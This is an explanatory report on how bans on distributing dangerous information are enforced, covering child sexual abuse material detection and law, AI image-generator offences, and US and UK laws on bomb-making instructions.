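# How Broad Bans on Distributing Dangerous Information and AI Capabilities Are Enforced

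## What a broad ban on distribution is, and what counts as enforcing it

Governments have at various times forbidden people to distribute nuclear weapon designs, encryption software, bomb-making instructions and, since 2025, some AI models. A broad ban on distribution covers information or tools by subject matter, so it also prohibits many acts of distribution that would harm nobody, such as a physicist's lecture or a safety tester's experiment.

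Enforcement of these bans varies widely. Officials pursue some violations almost wherever they find them, prosecute a handful of others as examples, and leave others alone for decades while knowing roughly who commits them. One can rarely predict how a ban will be enforced from the wording of the law, and the number of prosecutions is a poor guide too.

### What makes a ban broad

A ban by subject matter does not require proof that the defendant intended harm, whereas an intent-based offence does. British law now has both in one statute, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Its offence on AI tools that generate child sexual abuse images depends on what the tool is. A separate offence, described in the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, covers carrying out certain internet activity with the intention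 of facilitating child sexual abuse. Subject-matter bans appeal to legislators largely because prosecutors don't have to prove such an intention, but they also make some harmless acts crimes.

AI developers had already run into this problem. Creating or possessing abuse images was a crime whatever the purpose, so developers could not test whether their own models would produce them, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The Act's remedy is an exemption, a permission written into the law or a licence so that the permitted conduct is not a violation. According to the factsheet, a minister may permit relevant organisations to possess the image generators for purposes such as testing, and Ofcom (the communications regulator) and the intelligence agencies have their own defences. In August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*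 still labelled section 72, the image-generator offence for England and Wales, "Prospective", meaning that it was not yet in force.

Licence schemes also forbid distribution without permission, but ordinary applicants can expect to get it. The typical violation is distributing without having applied. Licence schemes and broad bans differ in degree, since an agency that refuses nearly every applicant has in effect imposed a broad ban.

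Private rules differ from government bans. A website's terms of service may prohibit bomb recipes that the law allows, and a developer may attach conditions to a model that anyone can download. The company can close an account or sue for breach of contract, but it cannot imprison anyone, and its decision to overlook a breach is not a decision by the state. Governments still rely on these rules because platform moderators often see violations long before the police do.

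### What people distribute, and what anyone can take back

The thing distributed may be a bare fact, a set of instructions, working code, the weights of an AI model, or access to a model that someone else runs. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2019) placed the forms AI research can take on a scale of availability, from an idea through a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), a detailed paper and training data to trained models, source code and a ready-made product. Each step up the scale reduces the expertise an outsider needs to reproduce the result, which widens the group of people who could misuse the work.

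How easily people can use something is a separate question from whether anyone can take it back. Nobody can take a fact back from people who have learned it, and others may discover it independently. A publisher can withdraw a set of instructions, but not the copies that readers have saved. The same is true of code, though recipients can run it without understanding it.

Model weights are like code in this respect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the risks spread internationally and irreversibly after release, and that safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Its research priorities include tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation, on the grounds that prevention alone is unreliable once the weights are public.

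Access to a hosted model is the exception, because it can be revoked. The model runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and users receive answers without holding the weights. The operator can cut off one user, one country or everybody within minutes. It cannot take back past answers, and it loses control permanently if a thief copies the weights. Hagendorff's scale does not measure whether access can be revoked. Some of the ready-made tools he worried about in 2019, including Grover, a fake-news generator from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, were websites that took almost no skill to use but that their owners could switch off.

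For everything except hosted access, then, authorities can best enforce a ban before publication. Source control means acting at that point against the people or firms that first hold the information. Enforcement after publication can punish the distributor and slow further copying, but it cannot undo the release.

### The stages of enforcement

Enforcement has several stages, and a ban can fail at any of them. Someone must first detect the violation, then trace it to a person or firm. Tracing is often harder, because an investigator may find a forbidden file in seconds but never learn who uploaded it. An official then decides whether to act. If the official acts, the violator may face a sanction, from a warning letter or a fine to a prison sentence.

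Bans on distribution add one more stage, the removal of copies, because punishing the uploader does not take the file down. Removal usually falls to intermediaries, meaning the hosts, platforms, search engines and payment companies that other people use to distribute material. The new British Act imposes a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply, according to *Online Safety* (2026) by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Removal does not depend on the other stages, so a host can delete a file even if nobody ever identifies the uploader, and the file can stay online for years even if a court convicts them.

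The decision to act is the hardest of these stages to observe from outside. A decision to do nothing often leaves no record, unlike an arrest, which leaves one that a judge may review. In *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, first published in 1960, Joseph Goldstein (1998) pointed out that legislatures write criminal laws as commands, but police largely set the outer limit of enforcement by deciding when not to proceed.

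### Full enforcement, selective enforcement and toleration

Full enforcement means that authorities try to find and act on every violation. In *Police Discretion*, Herman Goldstein (1963), then a senior aide in the Chicago Police Department, described it as a policy under which police enforce every statute at all times against all offenders, with no authority to ignore a violation or let someone off with a warning. He illustrated the problem with a story about a city councillor who kept complaining about expired parking meters. The city manager eventually told him that the city could assign one officer to all its meters, one officer to each meter, or something in between, depending on how much money the council voted. No real ban has the resources for full enforcement, but the term is useful as the end of a scale for describing how close a given ban comes.

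Under selective enforcement, authorities act on a chosen minority of the violations they know of or could find. They may choose based on seriousness, publicity value, ease of proof or dislike of the offender. American courts allow most of this. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant claiming selective prosecution must show that the policy had both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose.

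A tolerated zone is a recognisable class of violations that authorities know about and could act on but regularly leave alone. It is narrower than general leniency, and an informed outsider can say in advance who is safe from enforcement. The legal scholar Tim Wu called the same phenomenon in copyright "tolerated use".

The political scientist Alisha Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, supplied the clearest tests for toleration, in a study of squatting and street vending in Latin America. She defined forbearance as intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law. The definition works as a series of questions:

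- Could the state enforce the law if it wanted to? If not, this is weak enforcement.
- Does the official in charge prefer not to enforce it? If not, one should expect ordinary enforcement.
- Can the state change its mind and start enforcing? If not, it has in effect legalised the conduct.

Leniency counts as forbearance only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The last question separates toleration from exemption, regardless of whether the leniency is secret. Holland's example is President Obama's decision in 2012 to suspend the deportation of young immigrants who had arrived as children. The policy was public and in writing, yet the next president could reverse it without changing the statute. People in a tolerated zone lack the legal defence that an exemption provides, so they depend on officials not changing their minds.

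Toleration can be revoked, which also distinguishes it from a law's falling into disuse. Holland notes that a state which has neglected an area for a long time cannot easily reverse course, while politicians who forbear keep up the information and procedures they would need to resume enforcement. Knowing that a law is never enforced is not enough to tell the two apart. In 1930 the political scientist Schuyler Wallace surveyed American district attorneys about laws they had effectively nullified. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025), a law review article that revives his findings, reports that almost all of the roughly 300 who replied admitted having many laws on the books "which they never enforced". Their lists included both adultery laws, which look like cases of disuse, and the alcohol and gambling laws of the day, which prosecutors elsewhere were enforcing.

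Officials also differ in what they tolerate. The article describes American cities where the chief prosecutor announced that the office would not charge certain offences, but the police kept making arrests for them. A person can therefore spend a night in a cell for an offence that the prosecutor will not charge.

### Ten prosecutions a year

Suppose a country bans distributing certain weapon designs, and its prosecutors bring ten cases a year. That figure is consistent with at least three very different situations. All the numbers below are invented.

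| | Ban rarely broken | Ban broken out of sight | Ban broken openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in the year | 12 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations known to the authorities | 12 | 12 | 10,000 |
| Prosecutions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prosecutions as a share of all violations | 83% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Prosecutions as a share of known violations | 83% | 83% | 0.1% |

If people rarely break the ban, ten prosecutions are close to full enforcement. If they often break it in secret, equally diligent authorities may still miss nearly every violation. If they break it openly ten thousand times, officials are choosing which ten cases to prosecute, and if the other 9,990 share a visible feature that protects them, those cases form a tolerated zone. The share of known violations that are prosecuted can be high whether violations are rare or hidden, so the share of all violations is also needed to tell those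 two situations apart. That second figure isn't enough alone either, because it is low whether the unprosecuted violations are hidden or open.

Official counts of violations depend on how hard officials look, so finding out whether a ban is rarely broken requires a count from another source, such as a survey or a systematic search for the forbidden files. Jin and Lee found in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* that detected violations rose by 11% when Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 potential violations. Such a rise is weak evidence that kitchens got dirtier, because the inspectors' method of looking had also changed.

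Distinguishing violations that authorities missed from those they ignored requires evidence of what they knew and what they did next. Complaint logs, referrals and internal memoranda can provide this evidence, as can the response to precise tips. If officials act whenever somebody gives them a name and an address, they probably failed to act earlier because they did not know about the violations. Better detection is a similar test on a larger scale. If authorities learn of many more violations but bring no more cases, ignorance was not the main obstacle to enforcement.

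But a shortage of staff can produce the same result as unwillingness. Holland (2015) argues that a state without the means to enforce will fail uniformly, while one that chooses not to enforce will fail in a pattern, for instance by sparing poor districts before an election. This test is helpful but not decisive, because an overstretched agency also sets priorities, and a government can deliberately underfund an agency to prevent enforcement. Her later article, *Forbearance* (2016), offers several methods for distinguishing politicians who are unable to enforce from those who are unwilling.

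*Wayte* shows how hard the question can be even with documents in court. The case concerned draft registration, not information, but it has unusually good numbers for each stage. In 1980 President Carter ordered young men to register. By mid-1982 the Selective Service System estimated that 674,000 of about 9 million had failed to do so, though the defence thought the true figure could be as high as 1 million, according to Education Week (1984). The agency adopted what it called passive enforcement, pursuing only men who had reported themselves or whom others had reported. It referred 286 names to the Justice Department, and prosecutors had indicted 13 of them when the trial court considered the case. One was David Wayte, who had written to the President to announce his refusal.

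Thirteen is about one in 52,000 of the estimated violators and about one in 22 of the men referred. The government first wrote to the men, usually sent FBI agents to talk to them, and dropped the matter if they registered late. Prosecutors nicknamed this the "beg" policy. A count of prosecutions leaves out these efforts, so the small share of referred men is not a sign of toleration either.

The judges disagreed about why the government had not pursued the hundreds of thousands who had kept quiet. The trial judge saw a strong inference that the government could have found them and chose not to. The appeals court accepted the explanation that their identities were unknown, and the Justice Department had received advice that a more active system was a long way off. The government knew how many violators there were but not who they were, so it had achieved detection but not attribution. Later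 events somewhat favour the government's account, because by 1985 the agency was able to seek out silent non-registrants and was doing so.

### Enforcement, compliance and harm

Enforcement is what the authorities do about violations, which is separate from whether people comply with the ban and whether it reduces harm. A law can look ineffective from its indictments alone even when most people comply, as the draft case shows. By March 1985, the government had indicted only 18 men and secured eight convictions or guilty pleas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Uphold Selective Draft Resister Prosecutions* (1985). Over the same period, non-registration fell from about 7.5% to about 1.2% (166,000 of 13.9 million).

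Other measures besides the 18 indictments helped raise compliance. The agency had begun to warn silent non-registrants individually, and a Justice Department spokesman called the new system "very effective" at getting men to register without charges. Non-registrants could also lose federal student aid, a penalty the Supreme Court had upheld the year before. Compliance can rise because of warnings, lost benefits or habit. Bans on information can also cause over-compliance, as when a host deletes lawful material to be safe. Prosecution figures don't show either effect.

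The figures cannot show whether registration made the country safer, because no draft was in effect. Compliance is an even poorer measure of safety for bans on information. Every publisher in a country may obey while readers download the banned file from abroad, leaving the danger about the same. Harm can also fall while the information stays freely available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists the screening of orders for synthetic DNA among the defences against biological attack. A laboratory that refuses to make a dangerous sequence reduces the risk even if the sequence is on a thousand websites. The size of that reduction is uncertain, since the same assessment found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against threats that involve AI.

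## Child sexual abuse material, the closest case to full enforcement

The ban on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) probably comes closest to full enforcement of any ban on distributing information, mainly at the removal stage. Large online services automatically find and delete copies of images that analysts have already identified, but police receive far more reports than they can investigate. AI image generators have made both removal and investigation harder.

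### How the ban works in the United States

Federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess CSAM. The main offences are in one chapter of the federal criminal code, which GovInfo publishes as *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children*. The Supreme Court has allowed such a broad ban because producing the material involves abusing a child. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it held that states could prohibit the sale of such material even if it did not meet the legal test for obscenity, and in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let them punish possession at home. The possession offence makes prosecution easier because the government does not have to prove that the defendant sent the images to anyone.

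Private companies do most of the detection, and many use hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. A company can compare the hashes of its users' uploads with a list of hashes of known images, without anyone having to look at the files. Microsoft and Google do this, according to *United States v. Braun*, an Eastern District of Wisconsin ruling on whether police obtained their evidence lawfully.

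The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit supported by the Justice Department, maintains one such list. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

Section 2258A of the criminal code requires a company to report suspected CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after it obtains "actual knowledge" of the material (text from Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*). Since 2024 the duty has also covered the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. But the law does not make companies search for any of this, and using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary, so a company that never checks its users' files can legally have very little to report.

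The reports go to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs as the national clearing house. According to Pfefferkorn in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, NCMEC tries to locate the user, may also try to locate the victim, and sends the report to the relevant police agency. It classes a report as a "referral" if the company has supplied enough information for police to act on, usually including user details, the imagery and a possible location. It classes other reports as "informational" because they contain too little information or concern a viral image that people have already reported many times.

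| CyberTipline in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 21.3 million |
| Reports from members of the public | about 170,000 |
| Images, videos and other files in company reports | 61.8 million |
| Referrals to police | more than 18.8 million |
| Informational reports | more than 4.5 million |
| Reports traced to the United States | more than 2 million |
| Reports escalated to police as urgent | more than 53,000 |

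Referrals and informational reports add up to more than the number of reports received, perhaps because NCMEC sends some reports to several agencies.

These totals are a poor guide to how much abuse material is in circulation. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, but NCMEC has cautioned that the drop does not mean less harm, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. One cause of the drop was a new feature that let companies bundle reports about the same viral content. Trafficking reports from online platforms rose after the law changed, from 8,480 in 2023, when reporting was optional, to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

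NCMEC's annual report doesn't give total arrests or convictions. About 77% of the reports NCMEC receives concern uploads by users outside the United States, and they go to police in 170 countries and territories, so a complete count would need data from all of those forces. Even then, dividing arrests by reports would be misleading, because one offender can generate many reports and the same images are often submitted repeatedly. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

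Most of what is known about police capacity comes from interviews. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024) drew on dozens of interviews with technology companies, police and NCMEC. The researchers called the CyberTipline "enormously valuable" and credited it with rescues and prosecutions. Their main criticism was that police cannot accurately prioritise the reports they receive. An officer who can't tell which suspect is currently abusing a child may spend days investigating someone who forwarded an old picture.

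The quality of the companies' reports is part of the problem. In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to determine where the offence took place. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services and X.AI, for which this was true of more than half their reports, though it says those two improved markedly in early 2026. Techdirt's *Our Online Child Abuse Reporting System Is Overwhelmed* blames misaligned incentives. A company risks a penalty if it fails to report something it knows about but loses little by sending a vague report, so it is safer to report everything.

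### How close each stage comes to full enforcement

Enforcement is most complete for known images on large platforms that choose to look for them. Matching is automatic and works at any volume. NCMEC also asks companies to take down specific material, and follows up until they deal with it. It issued more than 172,000 of these notices in 2025, and companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material.

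Even here, coverage is uneven. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to the CyberTipline, but just over 300 did so in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of all industry reports. The figures do not show whether those five host the most material or search for it most thoroughly, and a lack of reports from a platform is not evidence that it has no such material.

New images are harder to catch because a hash list covers only images that somebody has already found and reviewed. British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for files in the police's Child Abuse Image Database, but the scan will miss newly made images that are not in the database, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. AI generators worsen this problem because they produce new images easily. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and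 works to have it removed, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

On end-to-end encrypted services, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company cannot match its contents against a list and rarely gains the actual knowledge that would require it to report. The British government says that encryption on mainstream apps gives offenders security they could previously get only on the dark web. This is weak enforcement rather than toleration by Holland's first test, because governments want to act against these users but usually cannot see what they send. Police can still reach some of them through a seized phone, an informant or a report from a recipient.

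Prosecution is the stage furthest from full enforcement. About 2 million reports a year are traced to the United States alone, so police have to choose which to pursue, and NCMEC flags the urgent ones. They select mostly by the danger to a child and the quality of the lead. This selective enforcement has not produced an obvious category of tolerated offenses. Viral images come closest, since NCMEC marks reports about them as informational, but it still makes those reports available to police, and no official has promised not to pursue the senders.

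Britain officially estimates that up to 840,000 people there have a sexual interest in children, and the authorities have identified only a minority of them. Many may never have broken the law, since the interest itself is not an offence, but the estimate suggests there are too many potential offenders for police to deal with one by one.

### AI-generated images and the limits of American law

NCMEC says it received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting suspected CSAM in data for training AI models, and none of them contained information that police could use. Without them, the 2025 total is roughly 400,000, about six times the 2024 figure instead of 22 times. About 182,000 of the remaining reports concerned users who possessed AI-generated CSAM, generated or tried to generate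 it, or used AI to alter existing abuse images.

If such an image shows a real child, the ordinary American ban largely covers it. Congress extended the ban in 1996 to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including wholly synthetic ones, but the Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). *Ferber* was based on the harm done to children in making the images, and no child is involved in making a wholly synthetic one. The provision also covered images that were not obscene, whereas the First Amendment exception for obscenity covers only those that are.

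The government offered four other reasons for the ban, and the Court rejected each of them:

- Offenders might use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because it may reach children.
- The images might encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. The Court found only a remote connection between the two.
- Virtual images might sustain the market for real ones. The Court thought the opposite more plausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if fictional images would sell as well.
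- Prosecutors might be unable to prove that a real image was real. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower offence that covers obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. But *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and Steven Anderegg relied on it when the government charged him over AI-generated images. The case began with a CyberTipline report from Meta, which had detected images that an Instagram user sent to a minor. The government conceded that the images in the charges did not depict an actual child.

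On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026). The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remain. The government had argued that the technology has changed since 2002, but the judges found that the Supreme Court had already rejected its justifications and that only the Supreme Court could reconsider them. They said they had "some misgivings". Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a concurrence, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces with the opinion. The concurrence cites Justice Thomas's suggestion in 2002 that the government might gain a compelling interest in banning some lawful images if technology made the laws against images of real abuse unenforceable.

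The ruling directly affects only possession at home of obscene images that show no real child. In 2025 another federal appeals court upheld a conviction for *receiving* obscene images of fictional children, according to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. Most other federal prosecutions over AI-generated CSAM have involved altered images of actual children, Tech Policy Press reports in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*.

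*Anderegg* also shows a practical limit on enforcement. The defendant allegedly generated the images on his own laptop, and Meta found them only because he sent some through Instagram. If he had kept them to himself, no platform would have seen them, whether or not possessing them was illegal.

### Bans on the tools and on intimate deepfakes

Britain already punishes making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images, and a new offence covers the tools for generating them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* prohibits making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted to create or help create such images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover both downloadable weights and access to a hosted model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

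The government says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. That assurance depends on the words "made or adapted", which do not obviously cover a general-purpose model that somebody misuses. Defendants who possessed or supplied a generator can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Organisations that knowingly hold one for testing need the Act's exemption instead.

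Section 72 was not yet in force in August 2026, but a related power has been since the Act passed in April. It lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on illegal content online, to AI services. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* only permits ministers to make regulations requiring chatbots to protect users from illegal content, although UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that the Act itself already required this. By 31 December 2026, ministers must either put draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress.

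The European Union has also passed a ban but not yet enforced it. Its amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and ban AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM from 2 December, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban extends to "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, as Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a commercial site, noted before the law took effect.

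The American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is further along. It prohibits knowingly publishing authentic or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). It therefore protects adults as well as children. Platforms had a year to set up a process for removal requests, and they must now remove an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike the CSAM reporting system, this process depends on the victim to request removal, so an image the victim never discovers may stay online.

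The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platform duty on 19 May 2026. It had sent reminder letters to major platforms eight days earlier, according to the National Law Review, and it opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to comply. Each violation can cost $53,088, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

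The FTC then warned 12 "nudify" websites to comply immediately or face legal action, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). The letter states that it is not a formal determination that the recipient broke the law. These first steps were warnings, so they show that the agency was watching but not that it had punished anyone. In June, the law firm Orrick nonetheless described enforcement as "in full swing" in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

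### Tainted datasets and models

The same ban applies to the data AI developers use for training. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that LAION-5B, a public index of nearly six billion images on the web, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. Developers had used the index to train image generators. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled it, withdrew it without a court order and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The withdrawal did not affect copies that others had downloaded or models they had already trained.

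Companies now check training data for CSAM themselves. Amazon made 1.1 million reports of such material, and there were more than 12,000 other reports in 2025. These reports can lead to cleaner datasets even when they don't identify a suspect for police.

Models that offenders have adapted for abuse are harder to suppress. The IWF found an anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Once section 72 is in force, a British host that unknowingly stores such a model will avoid liability only if it removes the file or disables access promptly after learning what it is. People who keep copies they have already downloaded will be committing an offence, but police will have to find them one at a time.

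## Selective enforcement against bomb-making instructions and terrorist manuals

Bomb-making instructions have been sold openly for decades, so authorities have little hope of removing them from circulation the way platforms remove known abuse images. Instead, they prosecute a small number of the people who spread or keep them. American prosecutors have to connect the instructions to a violent crime that the defendant intended or knew about. British prosecutors can charge someone merely for having them, and the defendant then needs a reasonable excuse.

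Only the British law is a broad ban, because it covers a type of information regardless of the holder's purpose. It applies to people who collect and keep the material, while a separate offence covers disseminating terrorist publications.

### The American offence and the 1997 study

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein responded with an amendment that would have punished anyone who taught bomb-making or distributed information about it if they intended or knew that someone would use it for a crime. The Senate approved the amendment that June. House and Senate negotiators later dropped it and told the Attorney General to study the problem.

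The US Department of Justice says that for the study, which it submitted in April 1997, investigators searched their files for signs that bombers had used published instructions, and its lawyers reviewed existing law. The department concluded that anyone could easily get detailed instructions from "legitimate reference books, the so-called underground press, and the Internet". The Domestic Policy Council's *Report on Bombmaking Information on the Internet*, a White House summary, mentions one website with more than 110 bomb-making texts.

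The same summary reports that investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 recovered literature that suspects had obtained from the internet. This is hard to believe for the earlier years, when few people were online. The number is also weak evidence that the literature caused the bombings, because a suspect who owned a manual might have been able to build a bomb without it. The study called its evidence on this point circumstantial.

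The department supported a new but narrow offence, even though bomb-making instructions were already easy to find. It expected the instructions to keep helping bombers, and it thought the laws on conspiracy, solicitation and aiding and abetting left gaps.

The reason was the First Amendment, which the department read as generally barring the government from punishing people for passing on truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if the information would be dangerous when used. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects even the advocacy of crime unless the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A manual that a stranger may read years later would rarely meet those conditions. But the department argued that speech has much less protection when it is part of a crime, as when someone explains to an accomplice how to build a bomb.

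Its solution was to tighten the mental element of Feinstein's proposal. Congress adopted most of the changes in 1999, in a bill for the relief of the Kerr-McGee Corporation, after several failed attempts to attach the proposal to other legislation. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code now forbids a person to teach the making or use of explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, in two situations:

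- The person intends the information to serve a federal crime of violence.
- The person knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years. The second offence requires knowledge about a specific recipient, so it does not cover a publisher who only expects that one reader in ten thousand will build a bomb. Feinstein's first version might have. According to the White House summary, the narrower wording was more likely to be constitutional but would allow fewer prosecutions.

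Legal protection for a manual can depend heavily on its publisher's intent. In the civil case *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect a manual on contract killing. The publisher had stipulated that it intended to help criminals, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but few publishers would concede such intent.

### How Austin, Smith and Derrick came to notice

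Sherman Austin, a young anarchist from Los Angeles, was reportedly the first person charged under the new law. According to LA Weekly, the FBI had watched his website for nearly a year because of its inflammatory language and links to bomb-making instructions. Agents had also traced online boasts to the site, in which someone claimed to have defaced other websites and illegally probed an Army computer. They searched his home in January 2002 but did not arrest him. Police then arrested him at protests against the World Economic Forum in New York, and federal authorities held him for about two weeks before releasing him without charge. Six months later, the government told him it would seek an indictment.

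Merlin Chowkwanyun, a journalist who followed the case, told Common Dreams (2003) that Austin had not written the instructions. Chowkwanyun said that another activist had uploaded them to free space on Austin's server and that Austin had linked to them from his front page. He also said that the author had admitted all this to the FBI but never faced charges. A computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University hosted a copy of Austin's whole site. Most of this account comes from Austin's side, and the prosecutor declined to be interviewed.

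The statute can explain why prosecutors charged Austin and not the professor. HITBSecNews' *Anarchist Web Site Lands Man in Jail* (2003) reported that Austin admitted posting the links so that people could build bombs and use them at demonstrations. The professor presumably had no such aim. If so, he broke no law by hosting the same text, and the decision not to charge him was neither selective enforcement nor toleration. If the author uploaded the guide for the same purpose as Austin, it is harder to explain why he went free.

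Austin's admission needs some caution because he said he had wanted a trial but pleaded guilty after learning that a terrorism provision could add up to 20 years to his sentence. The judge, Stephen Wilson, found two successive plea deals too lenient. The second proposed four months in prison and four in community confinement. Wilson said he wanted to deter other would-be revolutionaries, and in August 2003 he sentenced Austin to a year in prison and three years on probation. During probation, Austin could not associate with anyone seeking to "change the government in any way".

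Jarrett Smith, a soldier at Fort Riley in Kansas, drew attention by offering to teach people. The FBI had been tracking him since March 2019 and had received information that he was giving out guidance on explosives over social media (UPI, 2020). In August he told an undercover investigator that he was looking for fellow "radicals" and talked about killing members of Antifa, a left-wing movement, and attacking a local news station (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, *Soldier at Fort Riley Charged with Distributing Instructions for Bombs*, 2019). In September he sent specific instructions to someone working undercover for the FBI. He pleaded guilty to two counts and received 30 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, *Former Fort Riley Soldier Sentenced For Distributing Info on Napalm, IEDs*, 2020).

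A sting like this fits the offence based on the sender's intent better than the one based on knowledge of the recipient's plans, because an undercover agent does not plan to bomb anyone. The police already had reason to think that Smith was teaching strangers about explosives, but under the narrow law they also needed evidence of what he wanted his pupils to do. They got that evidence when he talked about targets.

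Federal prosecutors in Missouri have since used the law to charge Jordan Derrick over public videos. Their complaint, reproduced in Counter-IED Report's *Missouri*, alleges that he began posting videos on several social media sites no later than September 2023, showing himself making explosives. It also charges him with manufacturing explosives without a licence and possessing an unregistered destructive device. Those two charges depend on what he allegedly made, so prosecutors could pursue them even if they could not prove what he expected his viewers to do.

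In all three cases, investigators had more than a text: Austin's political rhetoric and alleged hacking, Smith's talk of killing, and the explosives Derrick allegedly made. But three cases are too few to establish how prosecutors choose defendants.

### Britain's possession offence

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A reasonable excuse is a defence. The courts have narrowed the offence to documents likely to give a terrorist practical assistance, which excludes propaganda that only encourages terrorism. In a later ruling published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal added that the document must be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". Solicitors Journal's *Being unreasonable* describes section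 58 as dealing with material "for which an explanation is required".

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in *R v G; R v J* (2009) what sort of explanation would do. G, who had schizophrenia, said that he had collected the material to "wind up" prison officers who were provoking him. The Court of Appeal had considered itself bound to accept this as an excuse, because its own earlier decision in *R v K* had treated any purpose other than terrorism as sufficient. The Lords overruled that approach. The prosecution has to prove three things:

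- The defendant had control of a document containing information of the prohibited kind.
- The defendant knew that he had it.
- The defendant knew what kind of information it contained.

The prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose. A defendant's excuse must be objectively reasonable, and neither G's wish to annoy the officers nor his illness met that test. The Lords gave the example of a man who keeps the information for a bank robbery, which would explain why he had it but would not excuse him, according to Mental Health Law Online's summary of *R v G; R v J*.

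Section 57 of the same Act makes it an offence to possess articles in circumstances that suggest a terrorist purpose, but it is a defence to prove that there was no such purpose. The Lords criticised *R v K* for in effect copying this defence into section 58. Purpose matters under section 58 only as part of the excuse. In *R v A(Y)* (2010) the Court of Appeal confirmed that defendants may tell the jury why they had a document and argue that the reason was good.

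The Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 extended section 58 to people who view or otherwise access such information over the internet. Before then, the offence required a record or a copy. Police had found a version of *The Anarchist Cookbook* in the downloads folder of a phone belonging to Daniel Creagh, a London bus driver. At his trial in March 2018, he said he thought he had only read it and had not realised he had downloaded it, and the jury acquitted him. Since the 2019 Act, reading it online could support a charge even without a download. The Act also names journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses, which protects some of the people most likely to look at terrorist manuals for harmless reasons.

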